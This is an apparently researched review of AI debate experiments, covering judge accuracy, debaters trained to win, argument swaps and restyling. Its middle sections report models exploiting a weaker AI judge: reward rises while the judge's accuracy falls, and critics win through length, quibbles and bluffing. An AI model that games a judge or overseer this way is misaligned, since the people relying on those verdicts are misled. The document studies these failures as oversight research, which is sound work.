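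The study by Carro and colleagues compares human and AI judges without hiding any text from anyone. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with a single advocate. The rise is statistically significant, but it starts from an unusually low point, and random guessing after the debate would also be expected to raise accuracy, to 50%. The percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few people, random guessing could plausibly produce 57.6%. The result is encouraging for human judges but leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain. All the debates were between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so the study can't show whether more skilled advocates would have helped more.

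The debates' effect on AI judges' accuracy varied by model. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4% correct after reading them, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 79.0%, a fall that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start with a true or a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept to its starting position. After the debates, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the starting belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. On balance, it seems to have used the material from both advocates that suited its starting position. With a judge like that, accuracy could stay the same as both advocates improved, even if their arguments were excellent.

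### Training advocates to win

Training the advocates is the most severe version of the test. Picking the best of sixteen drafts improves an advocate by a limited amount. Training improves it more, because the model keeps whatever habits win, including tricks, and builds on them in later debates.

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training advocates to win could make a judge more accurate. They used the hidden-story task and a small open model, Llama 3 8B. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and they played out the rest of the debate from each. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in its side at the end. Training made high-scoring speeches more likely, without using the answer key. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had retrained on earlier judgements, because the original agreed with lone advocates 72% of the time.

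During training, the model's win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy in debates between copies of the model rose by 4 percentage points. Lone advocates trained the same way also became more persuasive, with their win rate rising from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

Over training, the debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted from the story. The lone advocates quoted less, although that trend was barely significant, and by the end 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the lone advocates. A relevant reason should persuade any competent judge, but an argument that exploits one judge's quirk may not work on another. Comparing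 judges is easy to run and needs no answer key, but it isn't conclusive because two AI judges can share a weakness.

Arnesen and colleagues also took debate apart to see which part of it helped.

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One advocate, arguing for one side | 68% |
| One advocate for each side, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| One advocate for each side, judged together, neither replying to the other | 75% |
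| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points thus appear before anyone answers an opponent, and the last two may come from the debaters' different training. One-round debates, which allow no reply, led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. The original case for AI debate depends on one agent pointing out the flaw in the other's lie, but in this experiment the benefit came mostly from letting the judge compare the best evidence for each side.

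In 2026, Kenton and colleagues put much more pressure on the judge than in the nine-task study, which had the same first author. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, using the share of favourable votes from a weaker AI judge as the reward. In the single-player version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it. In the debate version, a second copy of the model critiqued the solution before the judge voted. The solver received the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The judge never changed, and the experimenters used the correct answers only for measurement.

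They needed a measure of how well the judge's votes tracked the truth. Plain judge accuracy is a poor choice, because a judge who approves everything looks more accurate whenever the solver improves. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which counts all four combinations of verdict and truth. Let $w$ be the number of correct solutions that the judge approves, $x$ the correct ones it rejects, $y$ the wrong ones it approves and $z$ the wrong ones it rejects. Then

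$$\text{MCC} = \frac{wz - xy}{\sqrt{(w+x)(y+z)(w+y)(x+z)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose votes have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. The MCC is closely related to discrimination, the gap $D$ between the advocate's win rates when right and when wrong. If a share $p$ of the solutions is correct and the judge approves a share $q$, the formula reduces to

$$\text{MCC} = D \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

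Suppose a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right, and the judge approves 68 of the correct solutions and 7 of the wrong ones. Discrimination is 63 points and the MCC is 0.63. Then suppose the solver learns to persuade the judge without improving at mathematics, and the judge approves 73 of the correct solutions and 19 of the wrong ones. The reward rises from 75% to 92%. Judge accuracy falls only from 86% to 79%, but discrimination falls to 21 points and the MCC to 0.34.

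Something like this happened in the single-player version, where the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily. Eventually the solver's own answers got worse too. The model had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and the judge's explanations became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver kept most of what it had learned.

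At its best, the solver trained with debate got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% for the single-player version. Training directly on the correct answers, which served as a ceiling, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between the single-player version and the ceiling:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point gain is modest, and the reported 99.87% probability that debate did better somewhat overstates the evidence for it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because someone training a model on questions without known answers can't see when its accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop at the right moment.

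A further experiment suggests why models learned so easily to persuade the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, those rewarded for correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised. The gap was much smaller for models rewarded for convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues offer one plausible explanation, that a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

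### Opponents who win with bad objections

The critic was also trying to win and could exploit the same judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit. This kept the contest balanced, but a critic with 100 words may not have room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the experimenter restricts the players in some way.

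According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment the same year, with worse results. A model debated mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge and learned from the verdicts. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, since the model could already solve most of them and Wells and colleagues had to restrict how much it could reason. But the early runs without a length limit went wrong in a similar way, which suggests that the rules of the contest matter at least as much as the difficulty of the problems. The two studies also show why experimenters should measure the solver and the judge separately. A solver can keep improving while the judge gets worse, if a correct solution remains its best chance of getting past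 an unfair critic.

Even in the successful runs, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems as well as finding steps that the solver had skipped. Telling it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference. It often confirmed them early in training, but it was rewarded only for votes against the solver, and by the end it rarely conceded. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic relied mostly on bluffing. In that setting, letting the solver reply helped the judge, although the replies were aggressive in tone.

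It is not clear how skilled the opponent needs to be. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without any training. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each player picked its most successful ones. On one set of programming problems, picking solutions that appealed to the judge raised the win rate and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but picking stronger critiques brought no further measurable gain. On a set of logic puzzles, picking solutions the same way raised accuracy by about 20 points without a critic. The main experiments used only 28 problems, so small effects would have been easy to miss.

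Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Both findings could be right. Picking the best of 20 solutions is mild pressure compared with a full training run, and a fixed critic may be good enough until the solver learns to get around it.

In a last experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics on a fixed set of solutions, this time using the answer key. A critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. An advocate may be able to tell which answer is right and still fail to persuade the judge of it, so a low win rate does not necessarily mean that the advocate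 cannot judge the merits.

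## Swapping arguments between a strong and a weak advocate

An advocate who knows the right answer but can't persuade the judge might win if someone else presented the case. Argument swapping tests this by having one advocate deliver the content that another found. Ordinary debates don't allow this comparison because the same person supplies both content and delivery. Wang and colleagues found that the winners of public debates used more strong arguments than the losers, but the winners may also have been better speakers, and nobody knows how the losers would have done with the winners' arguments.

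### Four combinations of finder and deliverer

A full swap needs a strong advocate and a weak one. Each finds arguments for the assigned answer, and each delivers both sets of arguments. That makes four combinations, which all face the same opponent on the same questions. In an invented example, they have these win rates:

| | Strong deliverer | Weak deliverer |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong finder** | 70% | 62% |
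| **Weak finder** | 56% | 50% |

The strong finder's arguments are worth 14 extra points when the strong advocate delivers them and 12 when the weak advocate does. The content effect is the average of these two gains, and the delivery effect is the average gain from switching to the strong deliverer:

$$\text{content effect} = \frac{(70-56)+(62-50)}{2} = 13$$

$$\text{delivery effect} = \frac{(70-62)+(56-50)}{2} = 7$$

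The two effects always add up to the full gap between the advocates, here 20 points, so about two thirds of the strong advocate's advantage comes from content. The interaction is the difference between the two content gains:

$$\text{interaction} = (70-56)-(62-50) = 2$$

A positive interaction means that improving content and delivery together adds more than the sum of improving each alone. The weak advocate would gain 12 points from better content alone, 6 from better delivery alone and 20 from both, so 2 of the 20 points appear only when both improve. Perhaps an advocate with strong delivery is better at seeing which good arguments to dwell on. A negative interaction would mean that content and delivery partly substitute for each other, although a ceiling on win rates can produce the same pattern.

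The interaction is much harder to measure than the content and delivery effects. With 400 independent debates per combination, its margin of error is about 10 points, compared with about 5 for each of the other two. An 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 2 points would require roughly 18,000 debates per combination.

### How to run the swap

1. Have both advocates prepare a case for each side of every question. A third party then turns each case into a numbered list of claims, evidence and inferences, in neutral wording. This person needs a firm rule for what counts as one item. When two research assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 legal texts for Suttle and Lillis, they agreed on the number in only one, because one assistant consistently divided the texts more finely.
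2. Hand the list to the deliverer. Advocates should also deliver their own content from a list, or only the swapped combinations will lose whatever the list leaves out. If that loss were 3 points, the content and delivery effects in the example would stay the same but the interaction would rise from 2 to 8.
3. Forbid additions, and require the deliverer to use every item. A deliverer who adds evidence or drops the weakest points is changing the content.
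4. Check compliance. A reader who doesn't know which combination produced a speech marks anything the deliverer added, dropped or distorted. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) includes a similar check on research projects that carried out other people's ideas or an AI's. Reviewers scored how faithfully each project followed its idea, and the scores were similar for human and AI ideas.
5. Randomise which side each combination argues and who speaks first. In the detective-story debates run by Liu and colleagues, human judges were 63% accurate when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a larger gap than any effect in the example above. AI judges have the problem too. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge.
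6. Hide from the judge who found the arguments. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, challenged AI models' correct answers with arguments for wrong ones. Models gave up the correct answer more often if told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session. The increase averaged 7 points and reached 19 for one model, although the arguments were identical.

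The analysis also has to account for repeated use of the same list. If an advocate's list appears in 50 debates, those debates aren't 50 independent tests of the advocate's ability to find arguments. In the research projects, for example, human ideas scored significantly higher overall than AI ideas when the analysis treated all 181 reviews as independent, but not when it used one average score for each of the 43 ideas.

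### Why both true and false sides are necessary

A content effect of 13 points could come from finding better reasons or from finding more plausible falsehoods. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to use ground-truth cases and calculate the effect separately for right and wrong answers. Two invented advocates show the difference:

| Strong finder | Content effect when right | Content effect when wrong | Average | Change in discrimination |
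|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds better reasons | 22 | 4 | 13 | +18 |
| Finds plausible material for any answer | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The strong finder's content changes discrimination by the content effect for right answers minus the content effect for wrong ones. In the top row, discrimination rises by 18 points, so judges are 9 points more accurate if the advocate is right half the time. In the bottom row, the advocate wins more often but judges are no more accurate. The delivery effect should also be calculated separately for right and wrong answers, since clear delivery may help right answers more.

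An advocate with a firm grasp of the right answer can also be good at arguing for a wrong one. Nikeghbal and colleagues had seven AI models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions, then showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly. The three models that were hardest to talk out of a correct answer also wrote the most persuasive false arguments. GPT-5.1, one of the three, wrote 24% of the arguments that changed the most answers, while Llama 3.1 8B, the easiest model to sway, wrote 4%.

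Which model read the argument explained 77% of the variation in how often answers changed, while which model wrote it explained 12%. The study included only arguments for wrong answers, so it can't show how much the better writers would have gained when arguing for correct ones. It also doesn't separate the effect of content from that of wording, because the arguments passed between models word for word.

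### Handing over a transcript, a list or live advice

A whole transcript is the easiest thing to hand over, but it includes the finder's wording and order. In a written debate with hidden authorship, the judge would see the same text whoever delivered it. A transcript swap therefore makes sense only for spoken debates, where it isolates voice and manner. A new opponent may also raise points that the transcript doesn't address. If the opponent in the warehouse case reveals that the power log covers a different heater, the deliverer has no reply unless the finder anticipated the point. One-round debates avoid this problem because neither side replies.

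A content list suits the two-by-two design better because the deliverer chooses the wording and order. The deliverer can also use the list to answer an opponent, except on points the finder missed. But a weak deliverer may misunderstand the content. If the list includes a log showing that the heater shut off two hours before the fire, they might tell the judge only that the heater had been running that evening. A strong deliverer may improve weak content, for example by noticing that three old complaints about the heater all describe the same fault.

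Both failures make the content effect look smaller and the delivery effect look larger. Suppose the weak advocate misunderstands the strong finder's list, which lowers its win rate from 62% to 58%, and the strong advocate repairs the weak finder's list, which raises its win rate from 56% to 60%. The content effect falls from 13 to 9 points and the delivery effect rises from 7 to 11, so delivery now looks more important than content. The compliance check should catch most repairs. A short quiz on the list before the debate would catch many misunderstandings, which could then be corrected before they affect the results.

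With live advice, the finder watches the debate and sends the deliverer new points. This solves the problem of the new opponent, but the finder now decides when to raise each point, which is part of delivery. The finder may also send simpler points to a struggling deliverer, which would give the two deliverers different content. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which an AI coached elite debaters after beating them.

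Psychologists have studied a more extreme form of live advice, in which a speaker secretly repeats another person's words in real time. Stanley Milgram called such a speaker a "cyranoid". Corti and Gillespie (2014), in *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method*, had a child speak an adult's words and an adult speak a child's. Slate (2014) reported that people who met the man speaking for a 12-year-old boy thought he seemed "a bit dim", partly because he botched a question about Margaret Thatcher, but showed no sign of suspecting that the words weren't his. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, had people speak a chatbot's words. These experiments show that someone can deliver another source's content face to face without being detected, but they didn't test persuasion, and the source supplied the wording as well as the content.

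### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have had a strong and a weak advocate each present both their own arguments and the other's to a judge. Suttle and Lillis's study of appeal cases comes closest. Four AI advocates of varying skill argued 15 cases, sometimes from the facts alone and sometimes with a summary of the arguments lawyers made in the real case. If the stronger advocates won because they found better arguments, giving everyone the lawyers' arguments should have narrowed the gap between the stronger and weaker advocates.

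The stronger advocate's advantage narrowed slightly for 14 of the 20 AI judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against the much older GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won about three quarters of cases on average, with or without the summaries. This doesn't show that the advantage came from delivery, because the advocates could ignore the summaries or add their own points, so their arguments may still have differed a good deal in content.

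Suttle and Lillis then had each of those two models argue against a copy of itself, giving the summary to only one copy. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons (two advocates before four judges). Its win rate averaged 61% for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1. So the outside content helped, and it seems to have helped the weaker advocate more, as one would expect if that advocate had missed more of the good arguments. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. The cases also had no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the extra content improved the verdicts.

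Another experiment tested one of the swapped combinations, using product ideas instead of debates. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), GPT-4 rewrote 200 human ideas in the style of AI-generated ones. The rewriting did not make people more interested in buying the products, and the results rule out an increase of more than 2.3 percentage points. The best AI ideas therefore probably received higher ratings because of their content. The experiment did not include the opposite swap, in which people would rewrite the AI's ideas in a human style.

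### Replacing an AI persuader's reasoning

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) held an AI persuader's message fixed and replaced the reasoning that came with it. The persuader was Hunyuan-7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before its final message. It argued for wrong answers to exam questions that another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered correctly.

| What Qwen saw with the message | Share of answers changed to the wrong one |
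|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Blank filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the question | 32.4% |

Adding the reasoning raised the success rate by 19.5 points, but blank filler alone raised it by 16. An experimenter who compared only the top two rows would have credited the reasoning with a gain that came mostly from length. Repetition added less than it seems to. When Zhao and colleagues kept the total length fixed, stating the conclusion one extra time, surrounded by filler, persuaded Qwen about 73% of the time, and more repetitions made little difference.

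The bottom row looks most like a swap because it pairs Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with Hunyuan's message. Zhao and colleagues take the low figure as evidence that flawed or contradictory reasoning does harm. But nobody rewrote Hunyuan's message to fit Gemini's reasoning, which may have contradicted the message or even admitted that the assigned answer was wrong. Gemini's reasoning could also differ in length from the original. The result is a good reason to give the deliverer a list of content and let it write a new speech.

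These tests used one persuader and one judge, both small and now old models, and the judge had to reply with a single letter. Blank filler would hardly convince a human judge. Because Hunyuan always argued for a wrong answer, the tests also can't show whether length would have helped a right answer just as much.

Zhao and colleagues also passed arguments through an intermediary, which heard one model's case and then argued to a third model in its own words. On exam questions, Qwen3-32B persuaded the third model 54.2% of the time directly but only 19.6% through the weaker Llama 3 8B. They suggest that the intermediary often failed to reconstruct the reasoning. However, the intermediary argued for whatever answer it had chosen after hearing Qwen3-32B, so part of the drop may come from cases where it was never persuaded. A proper swap avoids this problem by assigning a side to the model that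 delivers the argument.

### The "Dr. Fox" lectures

The most complete crossing of content and delivery comes from research on teaching. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly described a lecture by an actor they had introduced as an expert, "Dr. Fox". He combined warmth and jokes with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and the audience rated him favourably. The experimenters took this as evidence that an attractive speaker can give people the illusion of having learned, but they didn't test what the audience had learned.

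*An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) used the same actor again, in six videotaped lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures contained 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, with digressions and circular remarks replacing the missing ones. The actor delivered each version once with enthusiasm and humour and once without. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

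| Delivery | Points made | Average test score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 12.5 | 58.0 |
| Lively | 14 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Lively | 4 | 9.5 | 53.9 |
| Dull | 26 | 9.5 | 48.7 |
| Dull | 14 | 7.7 | 35.5 |
| Dull | 4 | 8.4 | 34.4 |

For the lectures with 26 and 4 points, the earlier formulas give content and delivery equal effects on test scores, about 2 questions each. For ratings, the effects are 9.2 for content and 14.4 for delivery, with an interaction of −10.2. The extra content raised ratings by 14.3 when the delivery was dull but by only 4.1 when it was lively, and the 4.1 increase is small enough to be chance. If debate judges behaved the same way, a swap that used only an advocate with strong delivery could miss a content effect that an advocate with weak delivery would reveal.

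Lively delivery pleased the audience and also raised test scores. Ware and Williams couldn't tell whether the higher-scoring students had learned more or just tried harder on the test. Their design also differs from a swap between advocates, because one actor gave every lecture and the experimenters varied how much he taught, not how well chosen the material was or whether it supported a true conclusion.

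Later work weakened the original claim about Dr. Fox. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the experiment with the original video and ruled out "educational seduction", the idea that the lecture had fooled people into thinking they had learned something significant. People can enjoy a lecture without believing that it taught them anything, so a favourable rating isn't necessarily a mistake.

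Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed two experiments that varied a lecture's delivery, its content, and whether students had an incentive to learn. When the incentive was most like that in a real classroom, lively delivery raised only the ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while fuller content raised exam scores and the ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. When students had no incentive, delivery affected exam scores and every kind of rating more than content did. An argument swap could therefore exaggerate the effect of delivery if the judges have no incentive to reach the right answer.

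## Restyling an argument while keeping its content

To restyle an argument, the experimenter rewrites it in a different tone, order or vocabulary and shows each judge one of the two versions. If the claims, evidence and inferences are the same in both, any difference in the verdicts comes from delivery. Unlike an argument swap, restyling doesn't need a second advocate, who may misunderstand the content or improve on it. AI models can now produce hundreds of such rewrites, but they often change more than the experimenter asked for, so much of the work is checking them.

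### How to restyle a debate

1. Write a content plan before writing any speeches, in the same form as the list for an argument swap. One entry in the warehouse case might read: "The power log shows the heater off for two hours before the fire, so the heater didn't start it."
2. Write a plain speech from the plan, then a styled speech from the same plan plus an instruction about style.
3. Give both versions to raters who don't know which one is styled or which answer is correct. They mark every claim that is missing, new, or stronger or weaker than before. They should also confirm that the style has changed, because a failed restyling would look like a style that has no effect.
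4. Put the style on the correct side in half the styled debates and on the wrong side in the other half. Run some debates with no added style as well.
5. Show each judge only one version of a debate.

The fourth step makes it possible to answer the question of direction. Let $p_0$ be judge accuracy without the style, $p_R$ accuracy when the right side has it, and $p_W$ accuracy when the wrong side has it. Then

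$$\text{shift toward the styled side} = \frac{p_R - p_W}{2}$$

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{p_R + p_W}{2} - p_0$$

In an invented example, judges are right in 60% of the plain debates. Jargon moves accuracy to 68% when the right side uses it and 52% when the wrong side does. The shift, half the difference between those two figures, is 8 points, and average accuracy stays at 60%, so jargon is purely rhetorical. Putting the log entry next to the time of the alarm might instead give 72% and 56%. The shift is still 8 points, but average accuracy rises to 64% because the clearer order helps the right side more. An experimenter who restyled only the right side would see accuracy rise in both cases and might conclude that jargon helps judges find the truth.

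### Adding a style to one side or levelling both

Adding a style to one side's speeches shows how strongly that style moves judges, but not how much of a particular advocate's success comes from style, since that advocate may not use it much. An experimenter can measure the latter by rewriting both sides' speeches in the same plain style. If a strong advocate wins 70% of cases with the original speeches and 62% with the rewritten ones, 8 of the 20 points above an even split depended on style and 12 remained after the rewrite.

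Some of those 12 points may still come from delivery, because a rewriter who changes only the wording leaves the order and emphasis in place. A rewriter who clarifies a muddled speech can also supply an inference that the weaker advocate never made, which makes the stronger advocate's lead in content look smaller than it was. When the correct answer is known, the experimenter can compare judges' accuracy before and after levelling. If accuracy falls, the original delivery was helping judges see which side was right.

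In the product-idea experiment, GPT-4 made the styles more alike by rewriting human ideas to sound like AI-generated ones. The main experiment on debates added styles to one side at a time.

### Four interventions in detective debates

Liu and colleagues published that experiment in October 2026. They took four detective stories about minor crimes, such as the theft of a necklace, and had one AI debater accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave three speeches, which set out the facts, made the accusation and answered the opponent. Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones (four interventions, each applied to one side or the other, in two versions), for a total of 68 debates. The 369 judges each read one debate, without seeing the story, and earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the debater who accused the culprit.

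| Intervention | What the treated side does | What changes besides wording | Shift toward the treated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | Nothing, by design | 7.2 points |
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one early interpretation as the point of reference | Where information appears | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Uses one of seven faulty patterns of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | The inferences | 7.1 points |
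| Verbosity | Argues at greater length | An extra reason, with its own facts | 11.1 points |

Taken together, the interventions shifted verdicts toward the treated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

To get one number from treatments on opposite sides, Liu and colleagues used a signed predictor. Call the side that speaks first A and the other B. The predictor $X$ is $+1$ when A has the treatment, $-1$ when B has it and 0 in a plain debate. The model is

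$$\ln\frac{P(\text{judge picks A})}{1-P(\text{judge picks A})} = \alpha + \beta X$$

Here $\alpha$ allows for any general preference for A, and a positive $\beta$ means that judges move toward whichever side has the treatment. At the estimated values of $\alpha = 0.448$ and $\beta = 0.366$, 69.3% of judges pick A when A has the treatment and 52.0% when B has it. Moving the treatment from B to A changes both sides, so the effect of a single treatment is half the gap, or 8.6 percentage points.

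The model has only one $\beta$, so treatment is assumed to help each side equally. The plain debates fit this poorly, because 70.8% of judges picked A in them, compared with 66.9% when A had the treatment and 49.7% when B had it. Treating A brought no visible gain, while treating B lowered A's share by 21 points. Only 72 people read the plain debates, so the imbalance could be partly chance, but the 8.6-point figure is an average of two quite different results.

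The signed predictor doesn't record which side was right, but the published counts allow a check on whether the interventions favored the right side. Judges were right in 37 of the 72 plain debates and 153 of the 297 altered ones, or about 51% of each. On average, the interventions seem to have helped true and false accusations about equally, as rhetoric does. But the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and the judges did little better than chance, so they had little accuracy for rhetoric to reduce.

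#### What the 8.6 points include

None of the four interventions had a statistically significant effect alone, though verbosity came close (p = 0.052). About 75 judges saw each intervention. Only jargon was meant to change vocabulary alone, while the other three also changed content or where it appeared. Jargon's 7.2-point shift could easily be chance (p = 0.20). The study therefore gives good evidence that this mixture of interventions moves judges, but much weaker evidence that wording does so by itself.

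Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect. They showed each altered debate to six AI judges and regenerated it unless at least one judge changed its verdict toward the treated side and none changed the other way. That is reasonable in a study of manipulation, since a debater trained to win would also keep whatever works, but ordinary jargon would probably sway people less. The screening may also favour bad rewrites, because a speech that has accidentally gained a stronger claim is more likely to change an AI judge's verdict. Another AI judge scored the quality of the debates, but neither check tested whether the claims had stayed the same.

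The opponent's speeches stayed the same word for word. This isolates the effect of the restyling, but it also means nobody in the debate could point out a false dilemma or ask what the jargon meant. The result may therefore overstate how well such devices work against an opponent who can respond.

Asking judges about their reasons wouldn't have revealed the effect. After giving their verdicts, only 30% correctly identified the treated side. Those judges had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, but they may have called it biased because they had already rejected it. Of the 45 judges who said they had relied on physical evidence, 31 sided with the treated advocate.

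#### The first speaker's advantage

Speaking order mattered more than any of the interventions. Across all the debates, the judges' accuracy was about 22 percentage points higher when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first. The gap was wider in the plain debates, where accuracy was 75% versus 32%.

But the culprit's accuser always went first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the gap might reflect the stories rather than the speaking order. Votes from readers of the website that published the stories offer a rough check. In each pair, readers easily identified one culprit and were more divided about the other. The culprits led with 1,149 and 298 more "guilty" than "innocent" votes in the pair where the accuser went first, and with 1,005 and 395 more in the other pair. A large difference in difficulty between the pairs is therefore less likely, and speaking order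 is the better explanation. However, those readers had the full stories, and four stories are too few to settle the matter. Running every debate in both orders would have settled it.

### Adding and removing emotion

Two studies of emotional language had people check whether the rewrites kept the content. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) used 250 pairs of arguments in English or German. Each pair had an emotional argument and an unemotional one for the same position. GPT-4o removed the emotion from the emotional argument and added some to the other. Five people compared the arguments in each pair both before and after the changes.

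Chen and Eger had people compare each version of an argument with a different argument, rather than with its own rewrite, to hide the purpose of the test. A direct comparison would have made the difference obvious, and people might have answered according to their beliefs about whether emotion *ought* to persuade.

Three raters scored how closely the content of each of 50 rewrites matched the original. The average was 4.5 out of 5, where 5 meant identical content and 4 meant the same claims with differences in minor details. That is a good score, but a few rewrites can be bad without lowering the average much. The share of rewrites in which a claim changed would be more useful to an experimenter deciding which rewrites to discard.

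People's preference stayed the same in 54% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the source of the arguments. Emotion may still have had an effect in those cases, but one too small to reverse a preference. Not every reversal comes from emotion either, because people sometimes change their minds when they judge the same thing twice. It is more informative to compare how often added emotion helped with how often it hurt. In parliamentary speeches, it helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points on average. In a set of German arguments about subjects such as health and finance, it hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%. So a style that works on one subject can backfire on another, and an experimenter can't apply an estimate from parliamentary speeches to, say, a dispute about a power log. The arguments had no known correct answers, so the study can't show whether emotion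 moved people toward or away from them.

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) added emotion to fallacious arguments, trying eight AI models and four techniques. Human raters found that the faulty reasoning survived in 89% of a sample of 200 rewrites. The researchers dropped one technique, vivid description, because it often disrupted the reasoning. They then showed people 200 original arguments and 800 rewrites, and asked them to name the fallacy in each argument and rate how convincing the argument was.

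People were worse at naming the fallacies in the rewritten arguments. Their F1 score, averaged over fallacy types, fell from 0.563 on the originals to about 0.48 on the rewrites, a relative drop of 14.5%. They rated the rewrites only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, so an experiment that recorded only those ratings would have missed the decline.

Part of that damage may come from failed rewrites. If a rewrite accidentally repairs a fallacy, a reader who finds nothing wrong with the argument is correct but is marked wrong. The share of arguments that people labelled fallacious fell only from 91% to 86%, and a modest number of repaired arguments could explain some of that drop.

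A rewrite can also preserve an argument's reasoning but change its content. One rewrite supported a claim about the paranormal by adding that the speaker and some friends had explored a haunted hotel and captured "some compelling evidence". The argument is still bad, but it now includes new testimony. Even a small change in wording can alter a claim, as when another rewrite turned people who "don't like" K-pop into people who "hate" it. A blind rater in a restyling experiment should mark both as changes.

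### Why the author's approval isn't enough

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to have someone other than the original writer judge whether a rewritten argument is faithful. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited it in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63%.

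Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, and made the text seem 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. Writers also seemed better educated and richer. Most writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make their views look more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that did.

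The size of the change depended on what the AI had to work with.

| What the AI received | Average change across 20 scales |
|---|---|
| A number showing how far the writer agreed | 10.5 points |
| The writer's bullet points | 10.2 points |
| The full paragraph, with a request to improve it | 6.0 points |
| The full paragraph, with a request to rewrite it | 4.8 points |

The last row is the closest to restyling, because the AI had all the writer's content and was told to keep the length the same. Nearly half of the largest change remained. In a debate experiment, a judge who read such a rewrite would respond to what seemed like a different speaker as well as to the intended style.

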